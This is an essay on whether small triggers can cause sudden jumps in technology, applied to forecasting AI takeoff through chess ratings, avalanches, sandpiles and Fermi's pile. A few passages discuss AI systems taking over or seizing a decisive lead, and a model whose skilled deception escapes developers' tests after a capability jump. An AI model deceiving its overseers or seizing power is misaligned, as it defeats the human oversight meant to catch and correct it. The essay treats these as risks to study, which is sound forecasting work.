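# Can small causes set off sudden jumps in technology? Triggers, preconditions and AI forecasting

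## What does it mean for a small cause to set off a technological jump?

A single footstep can release an avalanche weighing thousands of times as much as the walker, even though the walker adds almost nothing to the load on the slope. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) think that progress in their field could behave similarly. They ask whether a minor algorithmic idea, meaning a modest change to how an AI system learns or computes, could produce a disproportionately large leap.

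The question is hard to settle, partly because "small" and "jump" are loosely defined. The same advance can be a jump on one measure and an ordinary year's progress on another, and an idea that fits on a page may have taken a laboratory a lot of work and money to find.

### Measuring a jump

The research group AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop, measures leaps in years. A discontinuity, or jump, is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate on some stated measure. The definition comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. As a formula:

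size of jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − (years since the last value)

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Since elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress counts as no jump. For a quantity that grows by a constant percentage, the calculation uses doublings. If the quantity doubles every two years, an eightfold advance is three doublings, or six years of progress.

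AI Impacts reports only jumps of at least ten years' progress, and calls those of a hundred years or more large. It excludes measures that start from zero, because on a measure such as "number of scooters", the first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress in one day. It calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend, because stray points are to be expected in sparse or scattered data.

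Computer chess is a real, well-documented case. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played chess programs against one another and published their Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the top rating rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. At the end of 2007 the leading program, Rybka 2.3.1, was rated 2935. A year later Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3238, 303 points higher. At 50 points a year, that is about six years of progress in one year, which put the top rating a bit over five years ahead of the trend. This matches AI Impacts' original figure for the jump, which the group dated to 2007.

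AI Impacts' later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, lists the same jump under 2008 and gives its size as four years. The starting point of the trend may explain the difference. The top rating on the list was 1631 in 1984 and 1827 in 1985, so a trend line starting in 1984 rises about 57 points a year, while one starting in 1985 rises about 50. Measured against the steeper line, the jump is a little over four years. Either way, it falls well short of the ten-year threshold, and AI Impacts mentions it only because the rest of the record is so regular.

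The jump also combined two advances, because the association moved to a faster test computer just as Deep Rybka 3 arrived. The ratings in *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) make it possible to separate the effects. Rybka 2.3.1 is rated 2922 on the old machine, Deep Rybka 3 is rated 3071 on the old machine, and the 64-bit version of Deep Rybka 3 is rated 3194 on the new one. The new program thus added about 149 points and the new machine about 123, with margins of error of about 20 to 35 points on each rating. The program alone would have made a jump of about two years' progress. Every year-end leader from 2001 to 2007 had run on the same 1.2 GHz processor while the computers on sale kept improving, so the change of machine added several years of gradual hardware progress to the record at once.

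### Fast and discontinuous

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. People often ask whether it will be fast when they mean whether it will come in jumps. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes speed from continuity in its textbook. Continuity describes whether capabilities improve smoothly and predictably or in sudden jumps, and even a fast takeoff could be continuous.

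Progress can become very fast without a jump. Suppose that some ability of AI systems has doubled every year for a long time, but the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Twenty doublings, a gain of about a millionfold, then fit inside a single year, and the last system is some 19 years ahead of the old trend. Yet if each doubling arrives as one new system, each system improves on the one before it by only a year's worth of progress at the old rate, so no single advance amounts to a jump of even one year. By contrast, the technology that went from 600 units to 800 may improve by only two units a year before and after its 95-year jump.

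Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasted a "fast takeoff", a breakthrough within a small group, with a "slow takeoff", a continuous acceleration across the wider economy or a large firm. He thought the slow version more likely because someone usually makes a slightly worse version of a thing before anyone makes the thing itself. These terms can blur the distinction, because a slow takeoff may still be fast in calendar time, as *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out. The same essay describes the sudden alternative: a "single key insight" takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, with no gradual progress in between. A small cause with a huge effect fits this sudden scenario.

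Jan Kulveit (2022), an AI safety researcher, used two cliffs to illustrate the distinction in a post on continuity assumptions. One is a true step, with nothing between bottom and top. The other is a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance, but it has footholds all the way up. One reader objected that developers never build a continuum of AIs, and that the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two successive language models, was clearly discrete. That seems right, and it is a good reason to measure jumps in years, since people who agree that progress arrives in separate products can still usefully disagree about how big the steps are.

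### The choice of measure and of axis

One invention affects many measures. For a new cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts lists measures including the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton and the number of injuries to workers. An invention can cause a jump in one measure without causing a jump in the others. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously in explosive power per dollar.

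AI Impacts has a theoretical explanation for that last pattern. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would hardly change. If this holds generally, the measures that people care about most directly should improve more smoothly than technical ones, though AI Impacts says it does not know how well the evidence supports the idea.

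Even a simple speed-up looks different depending on the measure. Grace notes that as a chess program runs faster, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating rises linearly. She cites an estimate that the program must run six times as fast to search one level deeper. She argues more generally that progress which is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other.

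Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. For the largest class of Royal Navy warships between 1637 and 1876, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts eleven jumps in tonnage, each equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, when the past trend is treated as a straight line or an exponential. When the trend is treated as a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising, it finds no jump of more than ten years.

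A claim about a jump is incomplete without its measure and its trend, but the measurement isn't arbitrary. AI Impacts looks for natural measures that people were already trying to improve. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games by playing against itself, may have been a jump in the ability to play many games with one system, but AI Impacts was unsure whether anyone had tried to improve that ability before.

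Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the horizontal axis. Kulveit observes that AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo look much less abrupt when the axis shows the effort spent on learning instead of the date. For example, suppose a score rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in training effort, and the field increases its effort tenfold every five years, so the score gains two points a year. If one developer then trains a system with a hundred times the usual effort, the score rises by twenty points at once, which is ten years of progress at the usual rate, but the new system still falls exactly on the old line when the score is plotted against effort.

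The right axis depends on the purpose. Calendar time matters to people who need time to react. Effort is the better axis for judging whether a new idea caused a gain, because a point on the old trend line means that the extra effort explains the gain. Changes can also be abrupt when plotted against effort. Kulveit raised the distinction because observers had seen language models gain some capabilities suddenly during training.

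### What makes a cause small

The developer in that example produced a ten-year leap by spending more, without any new idea. Whether that cause was small depends on which sense of "small" is meant, and this debate uses at least three. A cause can be cheap, requiring little money or labour. It can be simple, an idea that someone could explain in a few lines. Or it can be incremental, a short step beyond the previous system.

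Arguments for sudden AI progress use different senses of "small cause". AI Impacts reviews one argument under the name "one algorithm", which holds that intelligence may be conceptually simple, so researchers could find it in a few steps, perhaps a single step, each worth enormous progress. This doesn't imply that finding it would take few resources, since the search for a simple idea can occupy a whole field for decades. Another argument starts from human evolution. Humans are vastly more successful than other hominids (the family of humans and their nearest relatives), although little evolutionary time separates them, so a short step can apparently have very large effects. Here the cause is small in the sense of being incremental, but it may be far from simple, since it consisted of changes to a brain. Because the two arguments use different senses, evidence for one gives little support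 to the other.

Large jumps can also have causes that are small in only one sense. The steamship SS Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and, by AI Impacts' estimate, put ship size around 400 years ahead of its trend. The idea of building a much bigger ship was simple, but carrying it out was expensive.

The chess association's new computer was cheap and required no new idea about chess. But it had twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and its price reflected only a small fraction of what chip makers had spent over the years to make such machines possible. Buying it set off the jump, though nearly all of the purchase's effect came from that earlier work on chips.

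A trigger is the last event before a jump, without which the jump would not have happened when it did. A precondition is something that already had to be true for the trigger to have its effect. In the avalanche, the footstep is the trigger and the unstable snow is a precondition. In the part of the chess jump that came from hardware, the trigger was the switch to a better computer, and the precondition was that better computers already existed but had not yet been used for the rating list.

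The word "then" matters in the definition of a trigger. On a slope that is ready to slide, another walker might have released the same snow an hour later. The footstep determines when the avalanche happens, but its size depends mostly on the snow. Almost any large event has a small cause if we count only triggers, but hardly any does if we also count every precondition. A forecaster therefore learns little from the claim that a minor idea could set off a leap in AI without also knowing how much computing power, data and earlier research the leap would require, and whether they are in place yet.

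### Why it matters whether AI progress jumps

According to AI Impacts, a large discontinuity is arguably necessary for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that nobody else can overcome, or for everything to depend on the deployment of a single system. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks that a small group of people or AI systems could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that a takeover is less likely without one.

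The sense in which a cause is small affects who could gain such a lead. If the trigger were cheap, a small team could set off the jump, and outsiders who watch the budgets of large companies would have no warning. If the trigger were a simple idea that was expensive to exploit, the lead would go to whoever already owned the computers, and rivals could copy the idea once they heard of it.

Jumps also remove warning. Kulveit imagines developers who keep testing a large model on tasks that call for deception. If its ability to deceive grows gradually, they will see clumsy deception before skilled deception, and they can study it, try remedies, and slow down or stop. After a jump, the first deception they encounter may already be too skilled to catch. Moderately capable systems therefore give people more than one attempt at alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers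 intend.

People disagree about how much the extra attempts are worth. One commenter on *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that gradual progress gives more warning, because some of the weaker systems will presumably misbehave early, but worries that if the usual way of building AIs makes all of them misaligned, the older systems won't help restrain the newer ones. Kulveit does not equate continuity with safety either. He can imagine developers aligning individual human-level systems almost perfectly, and people still ending up powerless and with no idea what is going on around them.

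## What do the avalanche, the snowball and the chain reaction each say?

People usually use an avalanche, a snowball or a nuclear chain reaction to explain how a small cause can have a large effect. Arguments about AI use all three, but the mechanisms differ. An avalanche releases a load that built up beforehand. A snowball gathers snow faster as it gets bigger. In a chain reaction, each event causes further events, and the outcome depends on how many each one causes. Advance warning would therefore require measuring something different in each case.

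### How a slab avalanche starts

Dry-snow slab avalanches, in which a whole sheet of snow breaks away and slides, are the deadliest kind and the hardest to predict. *Modeling crack arrest in snow slab avalanches* (Meloche, Bobillier and colleagues, 2024) describes how one begins. A weak layer of snow lies under a slab, which is snow cohesive enough to move as a block. Extra load, such as a skier or a fresh snowfall, breaks the weak layer in one place. The crack stops there unless it is longer than a critical length, in which case it spreads through the weak layer by itself. The slab above then starts to shift downhill, stretching until it snaps across the slope and slides.

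The slab's weight supplies most of the force. Meloche and colleagues simulated a slab half a metre thick, with a density of 250 kg per cubic metre, on a 35-degree slope. At its weakest, the layer underneath failed at a shear stress (a force along the slope, per unit of area) of 1,000 pascals. The slab's weight puts about 700 pascals on the layer, about 70% of that breaking stress, before a skier adds any load. A piece of the slab measuring 50 metres by 50 metres weighs just over 300 tonnes, roughly 4,000 times as much as an 80 kg skier.

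Whether the slab slides also depends on the slope. Once the weak layer has broken, only friction holds the slab in place, and in this simulation it could do so on slopes of up to 27 degrees. A crack can also spread under gentler ground, where the slab stays in place. This helps to explain why people sometimes set off avalanches from a distance.

Researchers long explained the crack's spread by shear alone, with the slab slipping and breaking the next stretch of the weak layer. Later theories gave the main role to collapse, in which the weak layer crumples, the slab above it drops and bends, and the bending crushes the next stretch. Meloche and colleagues report that collapse drives the crack for the first one to three metres, and that on steep ground shear then takes over and the crack travels faster than shear waves can move through the slab. *Propagation of weak layer failure in snow slab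 avalanche release* (2026) gives a similar account, in which collapse matters most at the start.

Early on, breaks in the slab can slow or stop the crack. Once it enters the fast mode, they no longer affect its speed, and Meloche and colleagues assume that only a change in the snow or terrain can stop it. So an avalanche that has barely begun is much easier to stop than one that has travelled a few metres.

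A snowpack in this condition is metastable, meaning that it withstands small disturbances but gives way to larger ones. *A theoretical framework for dynamic anticrack and supershear propagation* (2023) also uses this term. A footstep sets off an avalanche only if it opens a crack of the critical length. A lighter animal crossing the same slope might have no effect.

Forecasters can use mechanical tests on the snow to check beforehand how easily the weak layer fails and whether a crack in it is likely to spread. In one of these, the Propagation Saw Test, the tester saws along the weak layer until the crack spreads on its own. The size of the avalanche is harder to estimate because it depends on where the crack stops, and Meloche and colleagues say the mechanics of this are not yet fully understood.

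### The sandpile model

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published a much simpler model of avalanches, now known as the sandpile model. In the original, each cell of a grid holds a number that stands for the steepness of the pile at that point. It is easier to think of the number as a count of grains. The rules are then:

1. Drop one grain on a cell chosen at random.
2. If a cell holds four or more grains, it topples and passes one grain to each of its four neighbours. A cell at the edge has fewer neighbours, so some of its grains fall off the grid.
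3. Continue until no cell holds more than three grains, then drop the next one.

Suppose every cell in a three-by-three grid holds three grains, the most it can hold without toppling, and one more grain lands on the centre.

| Step | What topples | Grid afterwards, row by row | Grains lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 3 3 3 / 3 4 3 / 3 3 3 | 0 |
| 1 | The centre | 3 4 3 / 4 0 4 / 3 4 3 | 0 |
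| 2 | The four side cells | 5 0 5 / 0 4 0 / 5 0 5 | 4 |
| 3 | The four corners | 1 2 1 / 2 4 2 / 1 2 1 | 12 |
| 4 | The centre again | 1 3 1 / 3 0 3 / 1 3 1 | 12 |

One grain has caused ten topplings and sent 12 grains over the edge. The order in which the cells topple does not affect the result. If every cell had held one grain instead of three, the same grain would have raised the centre to two and nothing else would have happened.

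Where the grain lands matters much less than the state of the grid. On the full grid, a grain on a corner causes nine topplings instead of ten and also sends 12 grains over the edge. But after the first avalanche, three more grains on the centre do nothing, and the fourth causes six topplings and sends four grains over the edge. The grains are identical, so nobody could predict these results by studying only the grains.

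The total load is also a poor guide, because the size of an avalanche depends on whether cells close to toppling lie next to one another. If the centre is empty and the other eight cells hold three grains each, 24 in all, a grain added to the centre causes no toppling. A grain added there causes six topplings if the centre and the four side cells hold three grains each and the corners are empty, even though the grid then holds only 15 grains.

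Snow seems to behave similarly. Meloche and colleagues describe early studies that modelled a slope as a grid of cells, with a weak layer whose strength varied from cell to cell. The whole slope was more likely to fail when neighbouring cells had similar strengths than when strengths varied at random. These models left out much of the physics of a fast-moving crack, so they are better evidence about how the pattern of strengths affects failure than about the size of real avalanches.

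Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld's main finding was that the pile reaches a sensitive state without anyone adjusting it. On a nearly empty grid, almost every grain stays where it lands and the load builds up. As more cells come close to toppling, avalanches travel further and carry more grains over the edge. Eventually the pile settles around the state in which it loses grains as fast as it gains them. This is self-organized criticality, the tendency of some slowly driven systems to settle where a small disturbance can cause an avalanche of any size.

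The same bookkeeping gives the average number of topplings per grain, because every cell must lose as many grains as it receives, which fixes how often it topples. Over a long run of randomly placed grains, the average is about 0.8 on the 3×3 grid and about 365 on a 100×100 grid. On the larger grid, hardly any grain causes close to the average number of topplings, since more than half cause none and a few cause thousands.

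Avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law, meaning their frequency falls as a fixed power of their size. If, for example, avalanches at least ten times as large were a tenth as common, then for every 1,000 avalanches of at least 10 topplings, there would be 100 of at least 100 and 10 of at least 1,000. Avalanches have no typical size, and very large ones are rare but not negligible. The pattern breaks down only for avalanches about as big as the grid.

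The model depends on slow loading and fast release. Each avalanche has to finish before the next grain falls, and each cell has to hold its grains up to a definite limit. Under these conditions a system can bring itself to a critical state, but whether a particular system does so has to be checked by observation. A real snow slope may go all winter without coming close to failing. Researchers have also tried the idea on subjects far from sand and snow. *Schumpeterian economic dynamics as a quantifiable minimum model of evolution* (Thurner, Klimek and Hanel, 2009), for example, describes its model of new products as a self-organized critical system.

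### The snowball

A rolling snowball grows because its size helps it gather more snow. Unlike an avalanche, it doesn't need a load that is already about to fall. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls a process whose output feeds back into its input a "cycle".

Suppose that a snowball doubles in weight every 10 metres:

weight after d metres = starting weight × 2^(d/10)

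If a snowball doubles in weight every 10 metres, one that starts at 1 kg weighs 1,024 kg after 100 metres. A ball that starts at 2 kg reaches the same weight after 90 metres, and one that starts at 10 kg reaches it after about 67. The starting weight changes only how soon the ball becomes enormous. On flat ground, or on a slope with no snow, the ball doesn't grow, whatever its starting weight.

Over a long slope, the growth rate matters far more than the starting weight. If the 1 kg ball doubled every 9 metres instead of every 10, it would weigh about 2,200 kg after 100 metres, which is more than the 2 kg ball would weigh at the original rate. Studying the slope and the snow would therefore help a forecaster more than weighing the ball.

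Whether an early lead grows depends on how you measure it. The ball that started at 2 kg always weighs twice as much as the other at the same distance, but the gap between them widens from 1 kg at the start to 1,024 kg after 100 metres.

The snowball is also a poor picture of a jump in AI Impacts' sense. Its weight keeps doubling every 10 metres, so it never rises above its earlier trend. The last 10 metres add 512 kg, as much as the ball weighed at 90 metres, and someone watching only the weight might well call that sudden, even though it is ordinary exponential growth.

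Starting size can determine whether a snowball grows at all if the ball also loses a fixed amount of snow as it rolls. Suppose that in every 10 metres the ball doubles in weight and then loses 1 kg to crumbling. A ball of exactly 1 kg stays at 1 kg. A ball of 1.1 kg grows to about 103 kg after 100 metres, while a ball of 0.9 kg shrinks faster and faster and disappears before 40 metres. One kilogram is therefore a threshold, a value at which a small change alters how the whole system behaves. The claim that a small head start affects only the timing holds when growth is strictly proportional to size, but it can fail when there are fixed losses.

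### The chain reaction

In an article reprinted in *The First Reactor* (U.S. Department of Energy, 1982), the physicist Enrico Fermi compares a nuclear chain reaction to a rubbish heap that catches fire by itself. Small pieces start to burn and ignite others. Whether the whole heap burns depends on how many new pieces each burning piece ignites.

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new events that each event causes. Suppose k is one half. One starting event causes half an event on average, those cause a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The general sum is:

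total events = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), for k below 1

If a chain has T events on average, these are the starting event plus an average of k new chains, each with an average of T events. So T = 1 + kT, which gives T = 1/(1 − k).

The total depends only on how far k is below 1, and it doubles when that distance halves. Raising k from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the total from 2 to 2.04, a change most observers would miss. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 moves the total from 50 to 100, so the same increase of 0.01 has about 1,225 times the effect. At k = 1 the sum grows without limit, and above 1 each generation of events is larger on average than the one before.

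Because k is an average, a chain started by a single event can die out even when k is above 1. Suppose that each event has a 55% chance of causing two more events and a 45% chance of causing none, so that k is 1.1. A chain can die at once, or it can branch and then die because both branches die out. The probability q that it dies out therefore satisfies q = 0.45 + 0.55q², and the relevant solution is about 0.82. If triggers are plentiful, this high failure rate hardly matters, because one of them will soon start a chain that keeps growing.

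### The Chicago pile

Fermi and his colleagues crossed the threshold at k = 1 under controlled conditions on 2 December 1942. Here k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. The team had built a "pile" of graphite with lumps of uranium embedded in it, in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other uranium atoms. The graphite slows the neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split an atom. Some neutrons escape from the pile, and impurities absorb others.

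Making the pile larger raised k because a smaller share of the neutrons escaped. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, estimates that the materials would have had an average k of about 1.054 if no neutrons had escaped. Leakage removed nearly all of the margin above 1, leaving k at about 1.0006 when the pile was complete and all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips were out.

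The readings taken during construction follow 1/(1 − k). Between layers 15 and 19, the neutron activity at the centre of the pile rose from 42 to 78 counts a minute. Between layers 51 and 54, it rose from 4,400 to 12,400. The three later layers added more than 200 times as much activity as the four earlier ones, although the layers were much alike. The physicists used these readings to predict that the pile would become critical at about layer 56, and they stopped at layer 57.

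Triggers were always present, because uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and Fermi's team needed no other source. The cadmium kept k below 1 until the day of the experiment, when the team moved the last control rod.

Allardice and Trapnell (1946), in *The First Pile*, reconstructed the day from interviews with people who were there. At 10:37 a.m. the physicist George Weil pulled the last rod part of the way out. The neutron counters sped up, and the recording pen climbed to a point Fermi had indicated and stayed there. Weil repeated this several times, and each time the intensity rose and levelled off. In the afternoon he pulled the rod out another foot, and Fermi announced that this time the trace would keep climbing, which it did. Each move had raised k, but only the last took it past 1.

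Yudkowsky gives the often-repeated figures that k was 1.0006 and the intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. That would be 14 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000. The value of k agrees with Fermi's report, but the other two figures are doubtful. Fermi gives a doubling time of about one minute with all the cadmium out, and a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. Relaxation time normally means the time in which the intensity grows about 2.7-fold, so someone may have mistaken it for the doubling time.

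Allardice and Trapnell give the 28-minute figure, with the reaction starting at 3:25 and ending at 3:53. A footnote in the U.S. Department of Energy's edition cites Herbert Anderson, who led one of the construction groups, for a start time of 3:36, which shortens the reaction to 17 minutes. The Nuclear Museum says Fermi ordered the shutdown after less than five minutes.

Fermi's own numbers suggest a shorter run. The pile reached only about half a watt before the safety rods stopped it. By his conversion from neutron activity to power, that is about 175 times the level recorded at layer 54, or between seven and eight doublings. Fourteen doublings from that level would have taken the pile to nearly 50 watts. This check is rough because the activity just before the last move of the rod is uncertain, but steady doubling for 28 minutes looks unlikely.

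The rise was slow because of delayed neutrons. Most neutrons leave a splitting atom at once, but a small percentage appear later, as the fragments of the atom decay. With k at 1.0006, the reaction needs about 1,155 generations to double. If each generation had taken a thousandth of a second, the intensity would have doubled in just over a second. It took about a minute, because the few late neutrons raised the average generation time to about a twentieth of a second.

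The reaction was also controllable because the pile exceeded k = 1 by only 0.06%, which is less than the share of neutrons that arrive late. The prompt neutrons could not sustain the reaction by themselves, so its growth depended on the late ones and was slower. The pile had a second, more dangerous threshold at a higher k, where the prompt neutrons could sustain the reaction alone and the intensity would have risen far too quickly for anyone to control by hand.

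Yudkowsky stresses the contrast between a k of 0.9994 and one of 1.0006. At 0.9994, each starting event leads to about 1,700 events in all before the chain dies out, while at 1.0006 the growth has no limit in principle. He is right that someone who expected layer 57 to behave much like layer 56 would have been badly wrong about the eventual outcome.

But crossing the threshold "was not spectacular", Fermi wrote in a recollection that the Nuclear Museum reproduces. The intensity levels off slowly just below the threshold and grows slowly just above it. Fermi found that with one of the control strips one centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. He could hold the pile steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then. A system can therefore pass a threshold long before anyone sees a large effect. How fast the effect grows depends on how far past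 the threshold the system goes and how quickly one event leads to the next.

### Telling the three apart

Real events can combine these mechanisms. The crack under a snow slab spreads as a kind of chain reaction, since each broken stretch breaks the next. In the sandpile example, the dropped grain directly caused one of the ten topplings, and other topplings caused the remaining nine, an average of 0.9 new topplings per toppling. A chain reaction with k above 1 grows exponentially, like the snowball.

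The three cases differ in what a second trigger does. After a slab has slid, there is much less snow left for another footstep in the same place to release. A second snowball on a fresh strip of the same slope would grow just like the first. In a pile already running with k above 1, one extra neutron makes no noticeable difference.

| Picture | What is stored or needed | What the trigger does | What stops the process | What an observer could measure beforehand |
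|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalanche | A load close to its breaking point: a slab over a weak layer on a steep slope, or neighbouring cells that are nearly full | Breaks one part, which overloads the parts next to it | Stronger snow, a change in terrain, or cells with room for more grains | How easily the weak layer fails and whether a crack spreads; the final size is much harder to estimate |
| Snowball | A slope with enough loose snow, so that growth feeds on size | Sets the starting size, which usually changes only the timing | Flat or bare ground, or losses greater than the gains | The growth rate, the length of the slope and the snow that remains |
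| Chain reaction | Enough suitable material, close enough together, for k to exceed 1 | A neutron starts a chain; moving the control rod raises k past 1 | Anything that brings k below 1, such as a cadmium rod, or fuel running out | How strongly the system multiplies a small input while k is still below 1 |

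## How are these pictures used to argue for sudden AI progress?

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive, and used the Chicago pile as one illustration in a larger argument. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he describes three ways steady effort can have abrupt results.

### Cascades, cycles and insight

In a cascade, one advance opens the way to a different one. Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. He guesses that our ancestors became better at modelling other minds, that this helped them to model their own, and that language and then politics followed. Politics rewarded anyone who could outwit the others, which increased the pressure to become cleverer. The series never started in chimpanzees. Another of his examples is farming, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing.

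On this account, evolution could produce what looks from a distance like a jump without speeding up, because each change happened to bring another useful change within reach. Yudkowsky admits that it seems very hard to predict what will cascade. He also has only one example from the range between ape and human intelligence, and it comes from evolution, which works very differently from human thought.

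A cycle, such as the chain reaction in a uranium pile, feeds its output back in as input and repeats the same kind of step. Economists can measure cycles of production because the steps repeat, but a scientific discovery happens only once, and discoveries have no common unit. Nobody can repeatedly make the same improvement to the same line of code either, so Yudkowsky doesn't expect a self-improving AI to grow as smoothly as the reaction in the pile. But if improvements regularly led to more improvements, he thinks an observer could look at the process as a whole and ask: "What is the AI's average neutron multiplication factor?"

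He means the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. Whether progress takes off also depends on how much those improvements are worth. Suppose each one leads to 1.1 others, so that k is above 1, but each new improvement is worth only 80% as much as the one that led to it. Every round is then worth 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as much as the round before, and the total never exceeds about 8.3 times the value of the first improvement, however many follow. Fermi didn't face this difficulty, because a neutron from a late fission is as able to cause another fission as a neutron from an early one.

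An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky's example is calculus, which people can apply to many problems without finding a new trick for each. One insight can lead to another, but repeating the same discovery brings no further gains, because nobody can redo Newton's work and get a calculus that is twice as powerful. Yudkowsky thinks that programmers with insights into intelligence may gain a sudden advantage over those without them. He expects a further jump when AI systems can do AI theory themselves.

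Some readers of the essay were unconvinced by the analogy with Fermi's pile. One commented that Fermi had a precise account of the mechanism and could state his predictions in advance, whereas Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model that gave numerical predictions. On this view, the analogy makes a sudden takeoff plausible but does little to show that it is likely. Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact and left readers to work out how it applied to AI.

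### Thresholds and missing pieces

Yudkowsky returned to the chain reaction in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, another writer on the dangers of AI. On the book's website, they answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably." They call what happens when the pile passes k = 1 a threshold effect, because a little more uranium changes the outcome completely although the atoms and neutrons behave exactly as before. Some measures of AI ability, including the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, have risen smoothly for years, but Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a smooth curve doesn't guarantee a gradual outcome.

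These pictures are also used to suggest that today's AI may lack a "missing piece", such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after training. Human intelligence may have worked only once each of many abilities was good enough. Once a laboratory supplies the last missing ability, its AI could pull ahead of all the others.

For example, suppose a project needs ten abilities, and an AI system finishes it only if all ten succeed. If nine succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 10% of the time, the system finishes about 9% of its projects. Improving the tenth ability to 99% raises that to about 90%. But if the other nine each succeed only half the time, the system still finishes fewer than one project in 500 after the same improvement. The improvement in the tenth ability is the trigger, and the high success rates of the other nine are the preconditions for its large effect.

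Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows how far away any such threshold is. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or progress might require a new design and a decade of research. They add that their main claim, that building AI far beyond human ability would kill everyone, doesn't depend on thresholds, but they see the possibility of one as a reason to act early.

The blogger niplav (2024) similarly argues in *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* that an algorithm which is 99% finished usually gives none of the benefit, because it "simply doesn't work". This is a reply to sceptics of a sudden takeoff, who often say that AI systems will be bad at improving themselves, and then mediocre, before they are good at it. niplav also notes that experience with neural networks suggests the opposite, since their performance tends to change continuously, but leaves open which intuition applies.

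The argument explains why a benefit might arrive all at once, but not why it would be large. Users still have the old algorithm while programmers finish the new one, so when it is ready they gain the difference between the two, which may be small. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the ease of copying software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers at once, but on each it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

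A large jump happens only if the last piece makes the new system much better than anything already in use. Yudkowsky gave examples of this in a written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said he knew of no earlier paper that contained all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and produced a currency with a tenth as many transactions. He also said that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in Go-playing ability. These cases show that a design can share most of its ideas with earlier designs and still do far better, but Yudkowsky chose them to make that point, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

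In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Soares says he mainly expects different groups to build AI in different ways, and some of the new systems to improve far more steeply than the old ones did, rather than one system to leap ahead while it is learning. AlphaZero's learning curve had no great leaps, but its makers had taken apart and rebuilt AlphaGo's design, and the new system learned much faster. Soares thinks a new system could sometimes overtake all of human knowledge in an afternoon.

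Suppose the best existing system scores 60 on some test and gains two points a month. A new design starts at zero and gains two points an hour. It catches up after 30 hours, and after a week it scores 336. That is 276 points above the old system, or eleven and a half years of progress at the old rate. Both systems improved at a steady pace, but a plot of the best score over time would show a jump. Grace replied that this was the kind of jump she had in mind, one system doing much better than its predecessor. So she and Soares agree about what would count as a jump, but disagree about how likely it is that someone will find such a design.

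### Byrnes's case for a small team

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that a small group could go from an obscure method to superintelligence with almost no warning. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He doesn't think large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent.

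Byrnes's evidence that a better method exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm. People have used it for farming, computing and space travel without any change in its design. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has found yet.

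Byrnes's estimates of what would follow are extreme. He guesses that human-level AI could train from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics chip, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. Going from the first impressive system to superintelligence, he estimates, would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and two calendar years at most. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could afford to use it.

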